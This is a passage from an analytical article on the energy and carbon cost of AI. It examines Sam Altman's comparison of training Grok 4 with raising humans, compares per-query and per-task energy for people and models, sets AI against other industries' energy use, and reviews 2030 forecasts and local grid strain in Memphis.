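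A child also needs a heated home, schooling and transport. The bottom row includes all of this, but it also includes freight, office air conditioning, and the factories and refineries that produce exports. No one seems to have published an estimate of the energy used specifically to raise a child, but it must lie between the figures in the two lower rows.

A very rough calculation can also include the evolutionary history Altman mentions. If 117 billion people have ever lived, and they lived for an average of 30 years (a guess) and ate 2,300 kilocalories a day, then together they ate about 12,000 exajoules of food, or 20 years of the world's current energy use. Dividing that among the 8 billion people alive today adds about 420 megawatt-hours to each person's total. The energy in the gas used for the training run then equals the total for 1,700 to 2,300 people.

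### Objections to the comparison

Gizmodo reported in *Sam Altman: Know What Else Used a Lot of Energy? Human Civilization* that people on social media called Altman's remarks "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman".

The most damaging objection to the comparison is that people eat whether or not AI exists. If xAI had never trained Grok 4, the same 16,000 people would have grown up eating the same food, so the run added 310 gigawatt-hours to the world's electricity use with no offsetting saving in food. Altman could reply that he never claimed a saving and was objecting to critics who count the energy used to train a model but, for a person, only the energy used in a moment's thought. That complaint is fair if the question is how much energy it took to produce each of them, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to build another data center, because that decision changes the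 world's electricity use and has almost no effect on how much people eat.

A small exception is that if AI does work someone would have commuted to an office to do, the commute and the office heating might no longer be needed. Altman didn't mention these, and they have little to do with 20 years of food.

A second difficulty with the comparison is that a developer can train a model once and then run copies of it for millions of people, while a person who has spent 20 years learning can do only one person's work. This difference favors AI. A person who works 1,800 hours a year for 45 years works 81,000 hours in total, so an American's food supply up to the age of 20 comes to about 1.6 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. The energy used to train Grok 4 would fall to the same amount per hour once the model had done 480 to 630 million hours' worth of human work. Ten million people would reach that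 range in a year if each got an hour of work out of the model every week.

That calculation assumes that the model stays in use. Developers often replace their models, sometimes within months, and each replacement needs another training run, while a person can work for decades after one upbringing and keep learning. Copying therefore greatly improves the comparison for the most popular models, but not for a model that few people use or that its developer never releases.

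Altman's argument about evolution also applies to AI models, because they learn from what people wrote. If the energy count for a person should include food eaten by the ancestors who worked out science, the count for a model should include it too, along with food eaten by everyone who wrote its training data. The best reply is that those people wrote for their own reasons and would have eaten anyway, so using their text took no extra energy. But the same reasoning removes the 20 years of food from the human side. Altman can count past food on both sides or on neither, and either way the training run's electricity adds to the model's side.

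Many critics disliked the idea of "training" a human. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Matteo Wong, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, argued in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), which the website Kritik Bakis reprinted, that Altman either sees people and machines as equals or thinks it is good marketing to talk as if he does, at a time when OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation above $800 billion.

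Comparing the energy use of two things doesn't imply that they are equally valuable. Researchers often estimate people's carbon footprints without insulting anyone, so the remark doesn't prove what Wong thinks it does about Altman's beliefs. The comparison does have a practical problem, because a child would need nearly all of the same food without ever learning to read. In life cycle assessment, when one process yields several products, as a dairy cow yields milk and beef, the analyst divides the energy between them by weight, price or some other rule. There is no sensible rule for dividing the energy used in raising a child between learning to reason and everything else. Altman's comparison assigns all of that energy to learning, which makes the human figure as large as possible.

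Wong also argued that resource use matters less than the contribution to climate change, and that carbon dioxide has risen because of turbines like those OpenAI is setting up at its data centers, not because of the evolution of 117 billion people. This is right about food itself, since the carbon dioxide people breathe out is carbon that crops recently took from the air, while burning gas adds carbon that had been underground. The distinction matters much less if the comparison covers everything a person uses. The average American causes around 15 tonnes of emissions a year, or 300 tonnes over 20 years, so Epoch AI's 154,000 tons for Grok 4 equals the emissions of about 510 Americans, which is within the range of 470 to 620 Americans for energy.

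### Energy per question

Altman also proposed ignoring training on both sides and comparing the energy used to answer one question. In a June 2025 blog post that Willison quotes, he had written that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain how OpenAI had measured this or what counts as an average query. His figure is at least close to the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reported for a median Gemini prompt, although Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman's figure predates GPT-5.

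A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so one full charge uses as much energy as more than 40 average queries. The claim Goenka mentioned would be true only of much heavier use, such as a request to an AI agent, which takes around 50 watt-hours, as much as charging a phone three times.

Whether a person uses more energy than ChatGPT to answer a question depends on how long the person takes. The average body in Kaye and colleagues' data uses 116 watts, and researchers usually estimate that the brain uses about 20.

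| | Time for the whole body to use as much | Time for the brain alone to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Average ChatGPT query (0.34 Wh) | 11 seconds | 1 minute |
| AI agent request (50 Wh) | 26 minutes | 2.5 hours |

The times would be two to three times as long if the electricity came from gas and the comparison counted the fuel.

Wong is right that the brain uses much less energy than even efficient models do for simple queries. Someone who knows the capital of France can answer in two seconds, using about a hundredth of a watt-hour of brain energy, some 30 times less than a model uses to answer the same question. Altman is right about longer tasks, such as a summary that would take someone half an hour to write.

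Neither version measures the extra energy a person uses to answer a question. A brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as when it is concentrating, and the rest of the body needs feeding in any case. A person who is already awake therefore uses almost no additional energy to answer, while the data center has to draw more power. The person who types the question also needs a device to read the answer, and a 30-watt laptop uses half a watt-hour in a minute, more than the query itself.

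### People and models on the same task

Some researchers have compared people and AI systems on whole tasks instead of single questions. They reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they counted different things for the person.

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, found that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than human writers do, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. They assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, and counted 50 minutes' worth of the average yearly emissions of a resident of the writer's country. This gives about 1,400 grams for a page written in the United States, where the average is 15 tonnes a year, and about 180 grams for one written in India, where it is 1.9 tonnes.

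One estimate puts ChatGPT's carbon emissions at about 2.2 grams per query, most of it from training. The training share is 1.84 grams, which is the estimated 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3 divided by the number of queries in a month, at 10 million a day.

Spreading training emissions across queries is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how much the model is used. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000 tons for Grok 4 by the same 300 million queries would give more than 500 grams per query, more than the Indian writer's page and about a third of the American's. With a billion queries a day for a month, it would be about 5 grams.

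Counting a share of all the writer's emissions is harder to defend, because the writer's home, car and dinner would produce the same emissions if the writer spent those 50 minutes on a walk. The paper also gives the emissions of the writer's computer alone, about 27 grams for a laptop over the time it takes to write a page. The model's emissions are still about 12 times lower than that, a far smaller margin than the headline ratios for American writers. But using the model avoids even those 27 grams only if the writer then turns the laptop off.

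Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) used a similar comparison in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, covering energy, water and cost as well as carbon. They found that American labor had 40 to 150 times the impact of Meta's Llama 3 70B for the same output, and 1,200 to 4,400 times that of Gemma 2B, a very small Google model. For labor in India, the ratios were 3.4 to 16 for Llama 3 70B and 130 to 1,100 for Gemma 2B.

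The method counts the footprint of a person's housing, driving and other consumption as part of their writing. The figure for Indians is about ten times lower than for Americans because Indians, on average, live in smaller homes, drive less and consume less overall. Using AI would therefore look much greener in Houston than in Chennai, even if the model, the document and the electricity were identical.

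*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) compared people solving problems on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, with a system built on a large language model working on the same problems. The model's carbon footprint was 20 to 44 times larger than the people's, and for half of the problems it couldn't produce a full solution.

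The study estimated the human programmers' energy use from the average time contestants spent on each problem, adding up the energy for coding, testing and debugging. It lists no separate item for food, housing or travel, so it appears to count only the energy used by the programmer's computer. That is the better choice for measuring the energy the work adds. The contestants may have been unusually efficient, since they practice solving short puzzles against the clock.

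Counting the contestants' total emissions, instead of only their laptops', would reverse the result. A 75-watt laptop on an average American grid emits about 34 grams of carbon dioxide an hour, while an American's total emissions average about 1,700 grams an hour, or 50 times as much. With the contestants' emissions multiplied by 50, the model would emit 1.2 to 2.5 times less than they would, instead of 20 to 44 times more. This still overstates the model's advantage, because a programmer would have to finish the half of the problems it couldn't fully solve.

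## Comparing AI with other industries

The world's AI data centers used about as much electricity in 2025 as cryptocurrency mining, and about a third as much as American air conditioning. Many other industries run mostly on fuel, so comparisons with them depend on whether one counts all their energy or only their electricity. AI can use far less total energy than such an industry but more electricity.

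The table compares AI with some other users of energy on both counts.

| | All energy per year | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 (once) | 0.31 TWh | 0.31 TWh |
| AI data centers, 2025 | 155 TWh | 155 TWh |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 150 to 200 TWh | 150 to 200 TWh |
| All data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 485 TWh |
| Making nitrogen fertilizer | 1,400 TWh | small, since factories use mostly gas |
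| Direct energy use on farms | 1,700 TWh | under 300 TWh |
| The whole food chain, 2015 | 21,000 TWh | at most 4,300 TWh |
| The world | 177,000 TWh (2024) | 28,600 TWh (2025) |

The cryptocurrency figure, from Our World in Data, covers all cryptocurrencies, not only Bitcoin. The figure for world electricity use comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The limit for farms is 280 terawatt-hours, which is what remains in Sims's estimates after subtracting tractor fuel.

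Steel, cement, aluminum and aviation also use a lot of energy, but they aren't in the table. Aluminum smelters use an electric current to separate the metal from oxygen, so they rank high among users of electricity. The other three industries get most of their energy from fuel. Blast furnaces burn coal, cement kilns burn coal and other fuels, and airliners burn kerosene.

Training Grok 4 took as much electricity as the world uses in about six minutes, or as cryptocurrency miners use in 14 to 18 hours. Fertilizer factories burn gas, so it is fairer to compare them with the gas burned to power the training run. That gas would run the world's nitrogen fertilizer factories for five or six hours.

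### Ranking by electricity or by all energy

How large American farming looks in a comparison depends heavily on whether all energy is counted or only electricity. Armstrong and colleagues' figures imply that growing the country's food, including making feed and fertilizer, took about 560 terawatt-hours of delivered energy in 2016. Electricity supplied 9 percent of that, or about 50 terawatt-hours.

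Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers use around 2 percent of American electricity. The United States used about 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2023, so 2 percent is about 80 terawatt-hours.

| United States | All delivered energy | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, with feed and fertilizer (2016) | 560 TWh | 50 TWh |
| AI data centers (2025) | 80 TWh | 80 TWh |
| AI divided by farming | 0.14 | 1.6 |

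AI uses 60 percent more electricity than American farming but a seventh as much energy. The figures come from different years, but farms would have had to change enormously since 2016 to close the energy gap. The true gap is probably wider, because Armstrong and colleagues leave out the natural gas that becomes part of the fertilizer.

Neither ratio counts the heat that power plants waste, most of which comes from generating AI's electricity. With that heat included, farming used about 640 terawatt-hours. If all of AI's electricity came from plants that turn 41 percent of their heat into power, AI would have used about 195 terawatt-hours, or 30 percent as much. This is the fairest of the three ratios for comparing how much farming and AI draw on energy resources.

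Our World in Data estimates that AI uses about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity but 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its primary energy.

The right ranking depends on the decision. Ranking industries by electricity use suits a grid operator, but it understates the energy use of industries that burn fuel, which matters to someone worried about climate change or the world's consumption of gas and oil. It can also make an industry look bigger as it gets cleaner. A farmer who replaces a diesel pump with an electric one moves up the electricity ranking but probably uses less energy overall.

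Investors seem to treat AI as small next to the energy sector as a whole. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) examined energy companies' share prices since ChatGPT's launch and found no general increase from AI's demand. But the valuations of gas turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear companies have become more closely linked to AI. Those businesses depend on growth in electricity supply, and AI accounts for a larger share of that growth than of total energy use.

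### Air conditioning, lighting and American factories

AI can be compared directly with air conditioning and lighting because all three run on electricity. Ostrovsky puts air conditioning at 12 percent of American electricity use, lighting at 8 percent, and AI at "only a few percent" in mid-2026. If the country uses 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, air conditioning accounts for about 480 and lighting for about 320. American air conditioners therefore use about as much electricity as the world's data centers, and American lights use about twice as much as the world's AI data centers did in 2025.

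These comparisons may not hold for long. In the next table, AI's energy use in the United States starts at 80 terawatt-hours in 2025, and lighting and air conditioning are held constant.

| Growth in AI's electricity use | AI overtakes lighting | AI overtakes air conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year, the recent trend in power needs | about 2027 | 2028 |
| 50% a year, as worldwide in 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |
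| 25% a year, the IEA's worldwide projection to 2030 | after 2030 | after 2030 |

Air conditioning is growing too, especially in hot countries. Evans (2026), in a Carbon Brief article on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, reports that cooling will account for 40 percent of the rise in the world's useful energy over the next decade. That figure isn't comparable with any of the shares above, because cooling looks larger measured as useful energy than as electricity. An air conditioner typically moves several units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses.

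Ostrovsky also compares the 100 gigawatts that American AI data centers could demand by the end of the decade with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. The guide describes only the industrial figure as an average and doesn't specify what kind of energy that figure covers, so both points need checking before concluding that AI will soon need five-sixths as much power as American industry.

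The 120 gigawatts for US industry must be electricity alone. It amounts to about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, American farms and food factories use about 870 terawatt-hours of energy of all kinds, and official US statistics count both as industry. If the 1,050 covered all energy, less than 200 terawatt-hours would remain for every steel mill, refinery, chemical plant and mine in the country. As electricity, 1,050 terawatt-hours is about a quarter of the national total, which is believable.

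The 100 gigawatts is almost certainly capacity, the most the data centers could draw at once, because EPRI defines power demand as peak demand throughout the white paper it wrote with Epoch AI. Ostrovsky's guide gives a present-day figure of tens of gigawatts worldwide. This also appears to be capacity, since it matches the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists for the end of 2025.

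EPRI assumes that AI data centers run at 70 percent of capacity on average. At that rate, 100 gigawatts of capacity would use about 610 terawatt-hours a year. That equals 58 percent of the electricity that U.S. industry uses, compared with 83 percent if the data centers ran at full capacity. It would equal a much smaller share of industry's total energy use, because factories also burn gas, coal and oil. It would be about 15 percent of the electricity the United States used in 2023, more than air conditioning uses now.

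### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasters measure different things, so their figures need converting before anyone compares them.

| Forecast for 2030 | Published | Figure | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run, EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | 4 to 16 GW at peak | 13 to 54 TWh for a 200-day run |
| AI data centers in the US, EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | over 50 GW of capacity | over 300 TWh |
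| AI data centers in the US, Ostrovsky | July 2026 | 100 GW, probably capacity | about 610 TWh |
| AI data centers worldwide, IEA | earlier in 2026 | 465 TWh | 465 TWh |
| All data centers worldwide, IEA | November 2026 | about 1,000 TWh | about 1,000 TWh |

The conversions from gigawatts assume 70 percent load. The 200-day figure is EPRI's estimate of how long frontier training runs could last by 2030 if they keep getting about 15 percent longer each year.

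EPRI forecast the power of the largest run from three trends:

> growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in length of runs)

It assumed that training computation would grow 4.2-fold a year, that hardware would become 33 to 52 percent more efficient each year, and that runs would get 10 to 20 percent longer each year. The midpoints of those ranges imply that power demand would grow about 2.6-fold a year, or 2.2- to 2.9-fold allowing for uncertainty in all three assumptions. The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

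Small differences in these growth rates lead to large differences in power after a few years. Starting from 100 megawatts, five years of growth leads to about 5 gigawatts at 2.2-fold a year and about 20 gigawatts at 2.9-fold. EPRI's published range of 4 to 16 gigawatts is consistent with a starting point closer to 80 megawatts.

The three trends also affect one another. EPRI warns that if training runs stop getting longer, developers might accept slower growth in computation instead of building bigger clusters, and that more efficient chips could encourage them to do more computing instead of saving power. EPRI didn't model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and it considers the upper part of the range less likely to be achievable.

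So far, the data centers are keeping up with the forecast. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the size of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. EPRI expected the largest training runs to reach 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana is already big enough for a run at the lower end of that range.

Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that all data centers together will use around 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about double today's level. The projection assumes governments' stated policies. Evans explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.

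That would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity. *Electricity 2026*, another IEA report, forecasts that the world will use 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 28,200 in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would account for about 9 percent of the increase, and the rest would come from other uses, such as industry, electric vehicles and cooling.

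The IEA and Epoch AI project very different electricity use for AI. Ostrovsky projects 100 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States alone, which at 70 percent load would use more electricity than the 465 terawatt-hours the IEA projected for AI data centers worldwide. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumed, AI would use over 1,200 terawatt-hours worldwide, more than the IEA projected for all data centers.

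Most of the gap comes from the growth rate. Electricity use by AI data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, while the IEA projects that it will triple by 2030, which requires growth of about 25 percent a year. If growth stayed at 50 percent, AI data centers would use nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 gigawatts implies a growth rate between the IEA's and the recent annual doubling. If the United States had between half and three-quarters of the 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, its capacity would have to grow 35 to 46 percent a year to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level by late 2028.

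### What could slow the growth

The IEA expects growth to slow because the supply of equipment can't keep up with demand. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need is scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Developers also wait years for grid connections. Many American developers plan to burn gas on site instead, but orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. A site also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand to have a reliable supply.

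Projects also fall behind schedule. In August 2025 EPRI listed a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI planned to build by 2026. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that 0.3 gigawatts were operating there.

Money could be a tighter limit than electricity, particularly for single training runs. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for xAI's Memphis cluster, which drew 150 megawatts at its peak. At the same cost per megawatt, a 4-gigawatt cluster would cost nearly $190 billion and a 16-gigawatt one about $750 billion. The largest technology companies already spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. The IEA says they cannot fund this much from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction now depends partly on whether investors expect AI to pay off.

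Better software and chips will not necessarily slow the growth in AI's energy use, because people keep giving AI larger tasks. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video, reasoning and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

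A rough check based on projects already visible supports the IEA's lower figure. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At 70 percent load, they would use about 310 terawatt-hours a year, almost exactly the increase that the IEA projects for AI between 2025 and 2030. The match may be partly luck, because some of that capacity may already be running and companies could still start new sites in time for 2030.

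Forecasts of this kind have been both too low and too high. Tanner and colleagues cite predictions from around 2022 that AI could consume as much as 20 percent of the world's energy by 2025, which was at least 100 times too high. They also cite an estimate that data centers could use about 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and another year of 17 percent growth would bring that to only about 570.

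EPRI's paper, by contrast, assumed only 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, a third of Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that year. This helps explain why the forecast for the United States rose from over 50 gigawatts to 100 in less than a year. The IEA's projection for all data centers in 2030 has changed much less. It was 945 terawatt-hours when made in 2025, 950 earlier in 2026 and about 1,000 in November.

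A comparison between AI and a slow-growing industry needs to date its figures, especially the one for AI. Farms' energy use in 2016 is still a reasonable guide to their use today, but a 2016 figure for AI would be useless, and one from 2024 is already too low by a factor of two or more.

### One site in one city

National and world averages also don't show how concentrated AI's demand for power is. According to EPRI, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 4 draws about 150 megawatts, or 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. The same 150 megawatts is only about 0.03 percent of average electricity demand in the United States.

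At 75 percent load, the site would use as much electricity in a year as about 94,000 American homes. Those homes would be spread over many neighborhoods, with wires and substations that utilities built over decades, and they would use power at different times. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, whereas Tanner and colleagues report that new power plants and high-voltage lines in the United States can take more than ten years to get through permitting.

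Farms are even more scattered. In a year, the site uses as much energy in electricity as about 19,000 average tractors use in diesel. Those tractors work in thousands of different fields, so no single place has to supply them all, and trucks can deliver the diesel in advance to be stored in tanks. Electricity is much harder to store, so a utility has to be able to meet the data center's demand at every moment.

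xAI filled the gap in Memphis with gas turbines. After doubling the site, it expected to draw 300 megawatts from the grid, about 10 percent of the utility's previous peak. A ranking of national energy users would hardly change when one company doubled one site, but the residents of Memphis had to live with the turbines.

This concentration also appears over larger areas. Data centers use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. Tanner and colleagues report higher shares for cities, 42 percent in Frankfurt and nearly 80 percent in Dublin. These figures cover all data centers, not just those used for training. Operators cluster data centers near customers and fast network connections, but being close to these matters less for training.

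Training also makes power harder to supply because the chips work in step. The IEA reports that server loads in AI data centers repeatedly swing by more than 50 percent of their rated capacity within a second. At a site like the one in Memphis, demand could rise and fall by tens of megawatts faster than most power plants can respond, unless batteries smooth out the swings. The IEA thinks data centers could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which might also help the surrounding grid.

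It would also help if data centers used less power during the few hours of highest demand. Tanner and colleagues cite a Duke University study which found that, with such cuts, the American grid could take roughly 100 gigawatts of extra data centers without new power plants. That matches Ostrovsky's projection for 2030. In a trial at an Oracle data center, software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and cut the site's power by 25 percent for three hours. But a company racing to finish a training run has less reason to pause it, and Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

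If the forecasts for single runs are right, a city like Memphis could not host the largest training runs. Even the low estimate for 2030, 4 gigawatts, is more than the peak demand of the city's utility, and the high estimate is over twice the capacity of the largest American power plant, which is about 7 gigawatts. Developers could divide a run among several sites. Google has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. But Epoch AI thinks companies will build multi-gigawatt sites before they try that, so each of the largest runs will probably still depend on the power supply of one or a few places.
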